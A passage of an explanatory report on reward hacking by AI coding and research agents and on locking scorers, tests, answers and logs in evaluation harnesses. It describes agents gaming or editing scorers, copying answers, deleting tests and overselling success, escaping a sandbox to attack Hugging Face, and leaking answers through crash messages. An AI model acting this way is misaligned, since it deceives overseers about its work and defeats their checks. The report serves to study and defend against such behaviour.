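These figures come from 20 runs each and differ by only a few runs, so it is unclear whether any of the sentences had an effect. None had nearly as large an effect as a lock. o3 did not misunderstand the request. When METR showed it one of its own plans and asked whether the plan matched what the user wanted, it answered no all 10 times.

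In May 2026, Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* offered a broader comparison, covering 13 models released in 2024 and 2025. The agents cleaned data, searched logs, sped up programs and reconstructed damaged datasets, often in steps that depended on one another. Every task could be solved without cheating. Thaman used a grader outside the agent's workspace to check the answers, and searched the agents' logs separately for cheating.

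Reward hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with an average of 6.5% across all models and tasks. Tampering made up 19% of the reward hacking cases, or a little over 1% of all runs. In one example, an agent that had to make a program faster reasoned that it could improve the reported speedup by changing the number of iterations in the benchmark.

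Even a perfectly locked scorer would not have prevented most of the other cases. One agent had to train a model and report its accuracy. It found that the submission checker never loaded the model file, so it invented plausible figures and submitted an empty file. In another task, o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, but it copied the answers from a folder of the grader's data that it found next to the log.

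Thaman then tried four ways of making the environment harder to exploit:

| Measure | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised file names or codes | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Removal of files the task did not require | 4.1% |
| Protected grader and specification, strict checks on output | 3.8% |
| All four together | 0.8% |

The measure closest to a scorer lock prevented more reward hacking than any other single measure, but still less than half of it. All four together prevented nearly 90%, while the share of tasks that agents solved correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman applied these measures to exploits that the 13 models had already shown, and expects future models to find subtler ones.

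### Agents that look up the answer

The coding benchmarks SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual consist of real bugs that developers have already fixed in public software projects. An agent with internet access can find the fix and copy it. Sometimes the fix is even in the agent's own folder, because the project's Git history contains later versions of the code.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, measured the effect in June 2026. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* compares the standard harness with a stricter one that removes the project's history before the agent starts and blocks the internet, except for a list of sites from which the agent can install software packages. These read locks don't protect the scorer from edits.

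| Benchmark and model | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

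The stricter harness changes how models compare as well as their scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8's lead over the older Opus 4.6 shrinks from about 15 points under the standard harness to 6 under the strict one. Composer 2.5 beats Opus 4.6 under the standard harness but loses to it under the strict one.

Cursor has some interest in casting doubt on public scores, because it sells Composer 2.5, which competes with Anthropic's Claude models, and Jain recommends benchmarks based on private code, such as Cursor's own. However, Composer had the largest drop of any model on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says Cursor does not regard Composer's standard score there as reliable. Cursor probably would not have published that result if it were trying to flatter its own product.

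Jain also had another AI model read 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro. It classified 63% of the successful ones as cases where the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. If the agent had been unable to solve any of those problems itself, its score would have fallen by about 55 points under the strict harness, but it fell by 14. Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved most of the problems it looked up, so a high rate of cheating does not always inflate the score by as much. The drop may somewhat overstate the inflation, because blocking the internet also stops an agent from reading ordinary documentation.

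### Real coding sessions

All of these figures come from tests. To study ordinary use, Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own staff and systems. A language model judged each session for "overselling", which meant giving a false or misleading impression of success, and "monitor evasion", which meant weakening a check on the agent's work without permission. A case was severe if it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences.

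In one session, a user asked the agent to update a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. The agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the integration tests. The remaining tests would have passed if anyone had run them.

The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%, compared with 0.1% and 0.0% of Transluce's own sessions. The rate of around 2% for each behaviour in Transluce's summary therefore applies only to the public sessions. Across both collections, about 1% of sessions contained severe overselling. The difference between the collections could reflect the models, the tasks or the users. Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because different models handled different kinds of work.

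An agent can oversell its work without touching a test, and many cases of monitor evasion involved skipping a code review, so neither behaviour is the same as test tampering. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 complaints that users had posted publicly, and a classifier labelled 45 of them (1.2%) as test tampering. That figure is a share of complaints, not sessions, and users can complain only about tampering they notice.

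### Current models

Some of the newest models behave no better than older ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes beyond the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. Constantin (July 2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models AISI had tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Most of them would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its cheating rates as minimum estimates because its AI monitor can miss cases.

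The widest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

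The tracker gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of all, and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives results for other models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates differ greatly even among one company's models. Gray Swan's own page lists Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%.

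These figures cover much more than changes to tests. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Locking a scorer would not have prevented this, because no scorer was involved.

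Gray Swan's headline rates do not separate the three kinds, so a designer cannot use them to estimate how often a model will edit its scorer. The rate in the relevant scenarios could also be higher than the average. If only 5 of the 25 scenarios gave the agent access to a scorer, and GPT-6.2 Astra did all its cheating in those, its rate there would be 4% instead of 0.8%.

### Do better-behaved models make locks unnecessary?

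When a model cheats in fewer than 1% of runs, someone who gives it a single task and reads the result carefully may well decide that a harness with locks is not worth building. Going without locks is much harder to justify for an agent that works through the night.

The more runs an agent makes, the more likely it is to cheat at least once, just as a trial that measures more outcomes is more likely to produce a false positive. If an agent cheats with probability p in each run, the chance that it cheats at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to some of the Gray Swan rates. One hundred runs is a night of autoresearch, and Karpathy's agent completed 700 in two days.

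| Rate per run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 8% | 55% | 99.6% |
| 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5) | 34% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 57% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Gray Swan designed its scenarios to reveal cheating, whereas most experiments in autoresearch may give the agent little reason to cheat. The runs would also not be independent, because one agent carries out the whole series and sees its earlier results.

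But autoresearch makes each case of tampering more harmful, because it keeps whatever lowers the score. In a set of 100 separate tasks, one false result spoils only that task, whereas in autoresearch a false low score becomes the score to beat. If the agent falsified only that result, it will discard later real improvements that don't beat it. If the tampering stays in the code, every later score is wrong too.

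A model's average cheating rate is also a poor predictor of its rate on a new task. All 13 models Thaman tested cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, where an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, and o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. The increase for Sonnet alone could be due to chance, but the pattern across all the models is unlikely to be. An agent looking for improvements also faces harder work over time, because it finds the easy improvements first.

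Instructions can also raise the rate. Jain observed more reward hacking attempts when the prompt told the agent to keep working without stopping. Autoresearch's brief puts similar pressure on the agent by telling it never to ask for human input.

Other agents can have an even larger influence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

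Locks are therefore most valuable before any tampering has succeeded. If the evaluator does not use an edited scorer, the false score does not enter the shared record as an accepted result, although other agents may still see the attempt. An autoresearch agent has no teammates, but it reads a log of its own earlier successes, which could affect it in a similar way to a shared record.

Designers also change models more often than they rewrite a harness. Someone who left the scorer unlocked because GPT-6.2 Astra behaved well might later switch to a cheaper model with a rate 20 or 70 times as high. Newer models are not necessarily safer. Rogero reviews several comparisons and finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. In June 2026, for instance, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. By November,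 an OpenAI model had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's benchmark.

This evidence supports locking the scorer even for the best current models. Locking has little downside, and published averages can't guarantee that a particular agent will go hundreds of runs without editing the scorer.

But good behaviour still matters, because an agent determined to get a high score may look for a way around the lock. Rogero describes several cases from 2026. When researchers at Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, blocked certain ways of retrieving code from GitHub, their agents tried other commands. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose a secret test suite. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to an evaluation. A lock that stops an ordinary agent from editing a file may not stop one that is willing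 to attack the computer that stores it.

### When training rewards tampering

The tampering described so far leads to a false score and a wrong decision about one piece of work. Tampering during training can also change how the model behaves later. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, including tampering.

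Thaman's results fit this account. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied far more on reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Their later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat on some tasks can also misbehave well beyond them. Its researchers trained a model in coding environments that it could exploit. Once the model was cheating successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its results worsened on all six tests for misaligned behaviour. They did not worsen in a comparison run that penalised cheating. According to Rogero's summary, the misaligned behaviour included deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training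 on human feedback removed the problem from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

According to InternetUA, a follow-up that Anthropic published in August 2026 similarly found that models which learned to cheat in training later developed more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic also found a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. The developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so the model doesn't learn to associate high scores with breaking rules. This limited the spread to other behaviour, although Rogero notes that later work has found gaps. Inoculation prompting also doesn't lock the scorer, so the scores remain unreliable and the model still gets practice at exploiting the scorer.

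A lock prevents edits to the scorer from raising the score, so training doesn't reinforce them, whether or not anyone notices the attempt. In 2025, METR recommended that developers repair a flaw in the scoring code when they find one, instead of punishing the model for using it. METR was concerned that a model punished only when a monitor catches it may learn to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect.

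## Which parts of the harness and the data must be locked, and how?

An agent has to edit some things to do its work, so designers have to choose what to lock. Under the definition of tampering, a part needs a write lock if an edit to it could change the verdict while the work stays the same. It also needs a read lock if seeing it could raise the agent's score without improving the work.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) applies almost the same rule to a research agent that can rewrite its own prompts and tools. The agent may edit whatever it could have a good reason to change, except anything that would let it change its own grade. The locked part contains the scorers, the hidden data, the archive of results, the budget and the policy on what the agent may do.

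Designers should apply the test to everything the verdict depends on, which can exclude some obvious files and include less obvious ones. In autoresearch, the agent could edit its copy of `prepare.py` harmlessly if the score came from a different copy. But an edit to a library that `prepare.py` loads could change every score, even if `prepare.py` stayed the same.

### Ten parts of the setup

The scoring code must always be locked against edits, since an edit to it can produce any score. It needs to be locked against reading only if it gives away answers. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a grading system meant to stay secure even when the agent has read all its code. Only the expected answers and a random seed have to stay secret. The team mistakenly left the correct move for a chess puzzle in a code comment, and an agent they had told to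 attack the system found it.

In software tasks, the test files largely determine the score, and an agent can pass by weakening or deleting a test. Any test that counts towards the score therefore needs a write lock. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, restores its own test files before scoring. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, point out that new files the agent adds survive this reset, and some can change how the tests run. Some tests should also be hidden. The agent may need a few visible tests to understand the task, but hidden tests with different values can catch a solution that works only for the visible ones.

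Held-out answers must be locked against both reading and editing, because an agent could otherwise copy them or change them so that its own wrong answers count as correct. Hiding the file doesn't help if the agent can work out its contents. MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions based on public data, made hidden test sets by splitting the data at random with a fixed seed, so anyone could repeat the split and recover the answers.

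A random seed is a number that determines the sequence a random number generator produces. Seeds that select or generate test cases need both locks. In SplitBench, the evaluator chooses a secret seed for each run, so an agent that knows the scoring code still cannot predict randomly drawn test inputs. Seeds for training a model can be visible, but the evaluator should set them. Otherwise the agent could train the same model with many seeds and keep the luckiest result, making its training recipe look better than it is.

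The scorer also depends on third-party libraries and tools, and an agent that alters one can change the score. Wang and colleagues found this problem in NetArena, a set of network management tasks, after a first round of repairs. The repairs protected the scorer's own functions but not a library it shared with the agent's code, and 69% of the tasks remained exploitable. The scorer should load its own clean copies of its libraries. These libraries rarely need a read lock, since most are public.

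The agent must not be able to change the clock or the compute budget whenever the result depends on them, as it does in autoresearch. The limits must be enforced outside the agent's code, but the agent should be able to see how much time it has left. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can improve an agent's harness, does both. Speed is harder to score than accuracy because a program can interfere with the clock that times it. SplitBench cannot score speed targets, so Houlamy and colleagues left out four tasks that had them.

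The baseline is whatever the work has to beat, such as the original program's speed or the best score so far. An agent that makes the baseline worse makes its own work look better, so the baseline needs a write lock, though it can usually stay readable. A lock doesn't help if the baseline is wrong from the start. In some NetArena tasks, the scorer originally compared the first attempt with an infinite number of errors, so any attempt counted as an improvement.

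Some tasks have no exact answer, so a language model judges the work. The choice of judge and its prompt both need a write lock, because the agent could otherwise make the judge more lenient and pass without doing better work. Even with the prompt locked, the agent can put instructions to the judge in its answer. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, uses tags to separate the agent's text from the judge's instructions. It also copies the rubric, the list of points the judge looks for, into the container only after the agent has finished.

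Logs record what the agent did and how it scored. An agent that can edit them can remove a failed run or raise a score that someone will rely on later. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends storing logs outside the agent's environment and making them append-only, so that new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed. Ganesan's system records the agent's tool calls directly instead of relying on the agent's account of them. The agent needs to read its own scores to make progress, but it doesn't need to read the expected answers or the logs of other runs.

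Permission settings need the strictest write lock, because an agent that can change them may be able to remove all the other locks. They determine which folders the agent can write to, which websites it can reach and whether it has administrator rights. The agent can safely read most of them, but not passwords or access keys. Locking the list of permitted websites does not control what the agent does on those sites. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got past their network controls by exploiting a software server that they had permission to use.

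| Part | What an edit could do | Write lock | Read lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring code | Produce any score | Yes | Only if it reveals answers |
| Test files | Remove or weaken a check | Yes, if they count | For hidden tests |
| Held-out answers | Make wrong answers count as correct | Yes | Yes |
| Libraries the scorer loads | Change what the scorer computes | Yes | No |
| Clock and compute budget | Give the agent extra time or hide slow code | Yes | No |
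| Random seeds | Select easy cases or lucky results | Yes | For seeds that produce test cases |
| Baseline | Make any work look like an improvement | Yes | Usually no |
| Judge model and prompt | Lower the standard | Yes | For the rubric, if it reveals answers |
| Logs | Hide failures or record false scores | Yes | For expected answers and other runs |
| Permission settings | Open the other locks | Yes | For passwords and keys |

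### What should stay open

The agent has to be able to edit the solution, because that is the work being judged. Before allowing edits, the designer should move any evaluation code, such as the time check in autoresearch's `train.py`, out of the solution.

The agent can also be allowed to edit its working notes, which help it remember what it has tried and don't affect the verdict. It can write its own tests too, as long as they don't count toward the verdict. An agent that checks its own work usually produces better work, and a false pass on its own test misleads only the agent. In SplitBench, the agent can run any tests it likes, but the evaluator excludes the agent's test files when it collects the solution.

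This separation matters even when the agent is honest. Houlamy and colleagues graded the same finished work with SplitBench and with the original graders, and the results differed in 18 cases. In 12 of these, the agent had changed the tests to fit its own code or added tests that did not compile, and the original grader had run whatever test files it found.

Locking too much can make honest solutions fail. SplitBench rejected seven attempts because they contained symbolic links (pointers to other files), and this was a mistake in two of the converted tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passed 142 tasks in each of two rounds under the original graders, but 140 and 134 under SplitBench. The difference is small and could be chance. However, SplitBench also turns off web search and discards software installed outside the task's folders, which can also cause such failures.

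### Four strengths of lock

The weakest lock is an instruction, which an agent can simply ignore, as o3 often did in METR's tests.

File permissions are stronger because the operating system enforces them. The scorer belongs to one user account, and the agent runs under another that cannot edit it. This takes almost no effort and prevents ordinary edits, including accidental ones. It fails if the agent has administrator rights, as it does in several popular benchmarks, or if the agent's code runs inside the same program as the scorer, as o3's did.

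Scoring on a separate machine puts the scoring code and the answers out of the agent's reach. The machine can be another computer, a virtual machine or a container, which keeps a program's files and processes apart from others on the same computer. *BenchShield* (2026) traces the points in a run that can affect the score. Houlamy and colleagues report its finding that a separate environment for the scorer would protect most of these points on four of the seven aspects it measured. But most software tasks require the scorer to run the agent's code, which brings that code onto the scoring machine. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment where the strongest attacker still succeeded in 63% of attempts despite a separate, clean container.

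The strongest of the four is to re-score the finished work in a fresh copy of the original environment. After the agent stops, the evaluator collects only the files that make up the solution, adds them to the fresh copy, and runs a clean scorer. This excludes altered tools, edited tests and programs still running in the background.

SplitBench also separates running the work from judging it. In one task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that `"abcdef"[::2]`, which takes every second letter, returns "ace". The evaluator runs the agent's version in a fresh container that receives the expression but not the expected result. A separate program outside the container then compares the output with the expected result. Even if the agent's code takes over the container, it can't pass by printing a message that the test succeeded, because the output has to match "ace".

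Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert 180 of 202 existing tasks to this system, at a median cost of about $10 each. SplitBench agreed with the original graders in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons, so the extra security rarely changed the verdict on ordinary work. The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks, of which the original graders accepted 230. SplitBench accepted none, but this was guaranteed because the team kept a converted task only once it rejected every attack written for it.

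The team then ran a more demanding test, in which they told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict without solving the task. Of its 307 completed attempts, 64 passed. None exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself. Most (47) passed because the original tests were too weak. One test, for example, checked only whether a file contained the right number, so the agent wrote a file with every number below ten million. Another 12 relied on published answers, 3 faked the required behaviour, and 2 passed because of mistakes in converting the tasks. The team had told the agent not to try to escape from its container, so the experiment provides little evidence about such attacks.

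Even the strongest lock does not fix a bad test. Ganesan's agents could not edit their scorers, but they exploited lenient ones four times, usually within a single round of work.

In autoresearch, a separate program could put the agent's `train.py` in a fresh folder, run it for five minutes and compute the score with a clean `prepare.py`. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a trusted process computes the metric. The evaluator would also have to keep the validation text on its side. Because `train.py` defines the model, the agent's code would still supply the probabilities in the bits-per-byte formula, and it could report a probability close to 1 for every correct token. To prevent this, the evaluator could ask for the probabilities of all possible next tokens before revealing the correct one, and check that they add up to 1.

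### A worked design: the Meta-Agent Challenge

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these locks for a task that resembles autoresearch. An agent had 12 or 24 hours to build and improve another agent, a program that uses a language model to solve problems in mathematics, science, competitive programming, software repair and command-line work.

The agent works in one container, which holds its instructions, a template and its own code. A second container holds the answers to two sets of problems, a development set for practice and a test set for the final score. The agent submits its program to the second container, which runs it on the development problems and reports which ones it got right.

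The agent cannot request a score on the test set without a password, which is in the script that runs the final evaluation. The system copies this script into the agent's container only after development ends. This delay is a read lock on the test results as well as the test answers. The agent may gradually fit its program to the development set over a hundred submissions, but none of them reveals how the program does on the test set.

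Calls to language models go through a proxy, a program in the second container that enforces the budget and logs each call. Without it, the agent could send its problems to a stronger model than the rules allow. After each run, an AI auditor reads the code and the logs. It flagged 5 of the 117 runs for cheating, and Lu and colleagues report that none of the five had an inflated test score. The auditor may have missed cheating in other runs.

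The design leaked once during development. The answers were in the second container, away from the agent, but the agent's submitted programs ran there too. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex submitted programs that crashed on purpose and put a question and its answer in the error message. The container returned the whole message, and the agent eventually collected all 591 development questions in the science task with their answers. The stolen answers did not help on the test set, which contained different questions.

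SplitBench avoids this kind of leak by giving the agent no feedback from the evaluation. That works for a final evaluation but not for autoresearch, where the agent needs scores to improve. An autoresearch loop can return only a few fixed fields, such as the score and the number of errors. It could probably also limit how often the agent requests an evaluation. Lu and colleagues found that the number of requests was a poor predictor of the final score, and that successful agents tended to work longer between requests.

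### What the BenchJack audit found

Lu and colleagues designed their locks before running the challenge, but many popular benchmarks have had to add locks later, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an AI system that audits a benchmark by looking for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. Across ten benchmarks, it reported 219 flaws in eight classes. Their Agent-Eval Checklist turns these classes into 30 questions for designers to answer before release.

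| Class of flaw | Advice from the checklist |
|---|---|
| The agent and the evaluator share an environment | Run the evaluation outside the agent's container |
| The agent can reach the answers | Keep answers and scoring criteria out of its file system |
| The evaluator runs the agent's text as code | Treat the text as data and check its format |
| The agent's answer can instruct the judge model | Mark off the answer, remove instructions and add rule-based checks |
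| The scorer matches text too loosely | Require exact or near-exact matches for short answers |
| The scoring logic has gaps | Make sure every check runs on every type of task |
| The evaluator trusts results from the agent's code | Copy the work out first, and verify the scoring scripts before use |
| The agent has unnecessary permissions | Grant only what the task requires, including internet access |

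Some of the advice takes only minutes to follow. A designer can run an agent that submits nothing, and any task on which it scores above zero has a flaw. The checklist also includes counting crashed tasks in the total, since an agent could otherwise raise its average by crashing on the hard ones. The broadest advice is to consider what would happen if the agent controlled each thing the scorer reads. This is close to the test for write locks, but it starts from the scorer's inputs, so it is more likely to reveal a forgotten library or settings file.

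The next table gives the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit before and after one round of repairs by a coding agent.

| Benchmark | Before repair | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
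| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

The repairs nearly always stopped the original exploit, but on six benchmarks BenchJack soon found new exploits that worked on most tasks. Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four benchmarks with the best results. After three rounds, BenchJack could exploit no tasks in WebArena or OSWorld and fewer than 10% in AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro.

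They conclude that the best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the data the scorer read came from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. In Terminal-Bench, FrontierSWE and SkillsBench, the agent had administrator rights in the scoring environment, so it could interfere with whatever the repair added. The two versions of SWE-bench also fit this explanation. The repaired Pro version reads test output on a separate host with stricter isolation, and it ended at 23%, compared with 80% for Verified.

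MLE-bench's repair moved the private answers out of the agent's container and replaced the fixed seed with a random one, but 74 of the 75 competitions remained exploitable. The test questions kept details, such as row numbers, that an agent with internet access could match to the original public data. Locking the benchmark's own files can't prevent this, because the answers are also available elsewhere.

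These figures measure what a determined attacker with full knowledge of a benchmark could do, not how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the exploits may be hard for a model to find during a normal run. The repair results are more useful to a designer than the near-perfect initial scores because they suggest separating the scorer from the agent before fixing individual flaws.

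### Guidance from CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, searched its own evaluation logs for cheating and published its advice in November 2025. In the overview, Hamin and Edelman distinguish agents that find the solution somewhere from agents that exploit the grader. At least 4.8% of the logs from an internal version of CVE-Bench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, contained a success due to cheating. For SWE-bench Verified, 0.1% of the logs contained a success due to finding the solution and 0.2% contained one due to exploiting the grader.

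CAISI recommends preventing edits to any file used in scoring, adding checks that the agent doesn't know about, and removing material that reveals the solution, such as the project's Git history. It treats internet access as a trade-off. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline, but in cybersecurity tasks it lets agents install software and visit approved sites, because it had seen legitimate uses of the internet there, such as reading documentation. According to NIST's background page, Scale AI found that blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%.

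CAISI also found that some of its instructions were wrong. On CVE-Bench, it had told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although its staff considered it reasonable to download the program's source code. An agent that obeyed the rule would have scored lower than one that ignored it. The new rule permits the source code and forbids published analyses and exploits. CAISI advises evaluators to state only the rules they intend to enforce, and to enforce them, for example by failing any attempt that breaks one.

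Evaluators should also document their locks. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and had to read others' transcripts to learn that they ran it offline. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes a standard record of a harness that includes which components may not change, how each is protected and who may update it. Readers of such a record could tell whether "read-only" meant a file permission or an instruction in the brief.

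### What write locks miss

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, the scorer was read-only, but the agents still found ways to get answers they were not supposed to have. The task was to identify which Quran verses appear in an imperfect speech transcript and to divide the transcript by verse. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour.

After each experiment, the scorer printed a report of the errors, including the expected verse numbers. In all three of its runs, Codex used these reports to write answers directly into its program. Codex's final programs contained 39, 19 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. The counts may include a few legitimate constants, but one Codex program matched a single garbled transcript directly to its answer. Codex's average error score was 0.007, compared with Claude's 0.078. The brief didn't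 prohibit writing answers into the program, and the scorer computed every score correctly.

The researchers then ran a second study with four changes. They kept 107 of the 258 recordings as a held-out test set, removed the expected answers from the error reports, told the agents about the test set, and isolated the runs from one another. None of the new Codex programs contained memorised verse numbers. On the main part of the held-out score, Codex's average error was 0.085 and Claude's was 0.121. Codex did have a good general method, but nobody could tell from the first study's scores how much of its lead came from memorisation.

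We can learn little about Claude or Codex in general from three runs per agent on one task. The researchers also made all four changes at once, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Removing the expected answers and scoring on new recordings probably mattered most, because without the answers there was nothing to memorise, and memorising wouldn't have helped on new recordings anyway.

The researchers introduced this isolation after an incident in an early attempt at the second study. A Codex run had its own working folder, but the folder shared a Git database with the other runs. The agent used that database to read the first study's logs and a Claude run's unfinished solution. The researchers discarded the attempt and from then on started each run from a fresh copy of the project with a single saved version, no other runs' work and no test data.

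A fresh copy of the project does not clear the agent's memory. Claude twice saved advice for "future runs" on the same project, using a feature that keeps notes between sessions. The notes had no effect, because the feature ties them to a folder and the researchers never used the same folder twice. They now recommend checking an agent's memory, global settings and account data after every run, since an agent can use any of these to pass information to a later run that should be independent.

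## Must the brief and the success criteria be locked too?

Suppose an agent has to make a program at least 20% faster without changing its output, and it manages 12%. Even if a scorer on a separate machine times the program correctly, the agent could still report success without giving a single incorrect number. It could restate the task as "make the program noticeably faster", or lower the threshold to 10%. It could report the time on the three inputs that improved most instead of the average. It could also repeat the measurement until one run happens to show 20%, and report that run.

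The brief and the success criteria therefore need a write lock, just as the scoring code does. The agent should usually be able to read them, because it can't do a task well without knowing what counts as success.

### What agents do when these choices are open

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that carry out machine-learning studies from the first idea to the finished paper. The task was to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. The researchers invented the task so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data.

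They first asked each system to choose 4 of 20 datasets, without saying how hard each one was. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty groups when the prompt listed the best previous score on each dataset, which hinted at its difficulty, and 18% when the prompt left those scores out. The other system, Agent Laboratory, chose the first four datasets on the list in about 80% of runs, whatever they were.

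The systems' choice of metric was careless but not obviously self-serving. Luo and colleagues gave them two equally valid metrics that produced conflicting results, and found no sign that either system reported only the more favorable one. But the order of the metrics in the prompt influenced which one the systems chose, and they sometimes replaced the user's metrics with others. In one run, Agent Laboratory reported 71% accuracy on a task where errors planted in the answers should have limited accuracy to about 70%. It had used only part of the test data and didn't mention this in its paper.

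Both systems also chose which experiment to report partly by its test score. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, then reversed the test scores so that the candidates with the best training and validation results had the worst test results. The systems still favoured high test scores, which means they chose an experiment using the data that should have been used to check it. The models behind these systems are now well out of date, so the exact percentages matter less than how many choices the brief left open.

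### One hundred experiments with no real gain

Suppose an agent runs 100 experiments and none of its changes makes a real difference. The scores still vary because training involves random steps. Assume this noise is normally distributed, and the researcher has run the baseline often enough to know its average score and its standard deviation, which is how much the scores typically vary. A change counts as a success if it beats the baseline's average by two standard deviations.

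A useless change passes this test about 2.3% of the time and fails with probability 0.977. The chance that at least one of the 100 passes is:

1 − 0.977^100 ≈ 0.90

On average, two or three of the useless changes pass, and the best one appears to beat the baseline by about 2.5 standard deviations. The same formula applies to a trial with many outcomes, but few trials measure 100 outcomes, while an agent can run 100 experiments in a night.

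The stopping rule matters too, because without a limit on experiments, an agent that continues until one change passes will eventually succeed. This takes 44 experiments on average, or less than four hours at autoresearch's pace.

Autoresearch has an even looser rule, since it keeps any change that beats the best score so far. If the scores of the baseline and all 100 experiments differed only by noise, the log would still contain about four "keep" entries on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2). Each would have a better score than the last, so a chart of them would look like steady progress.

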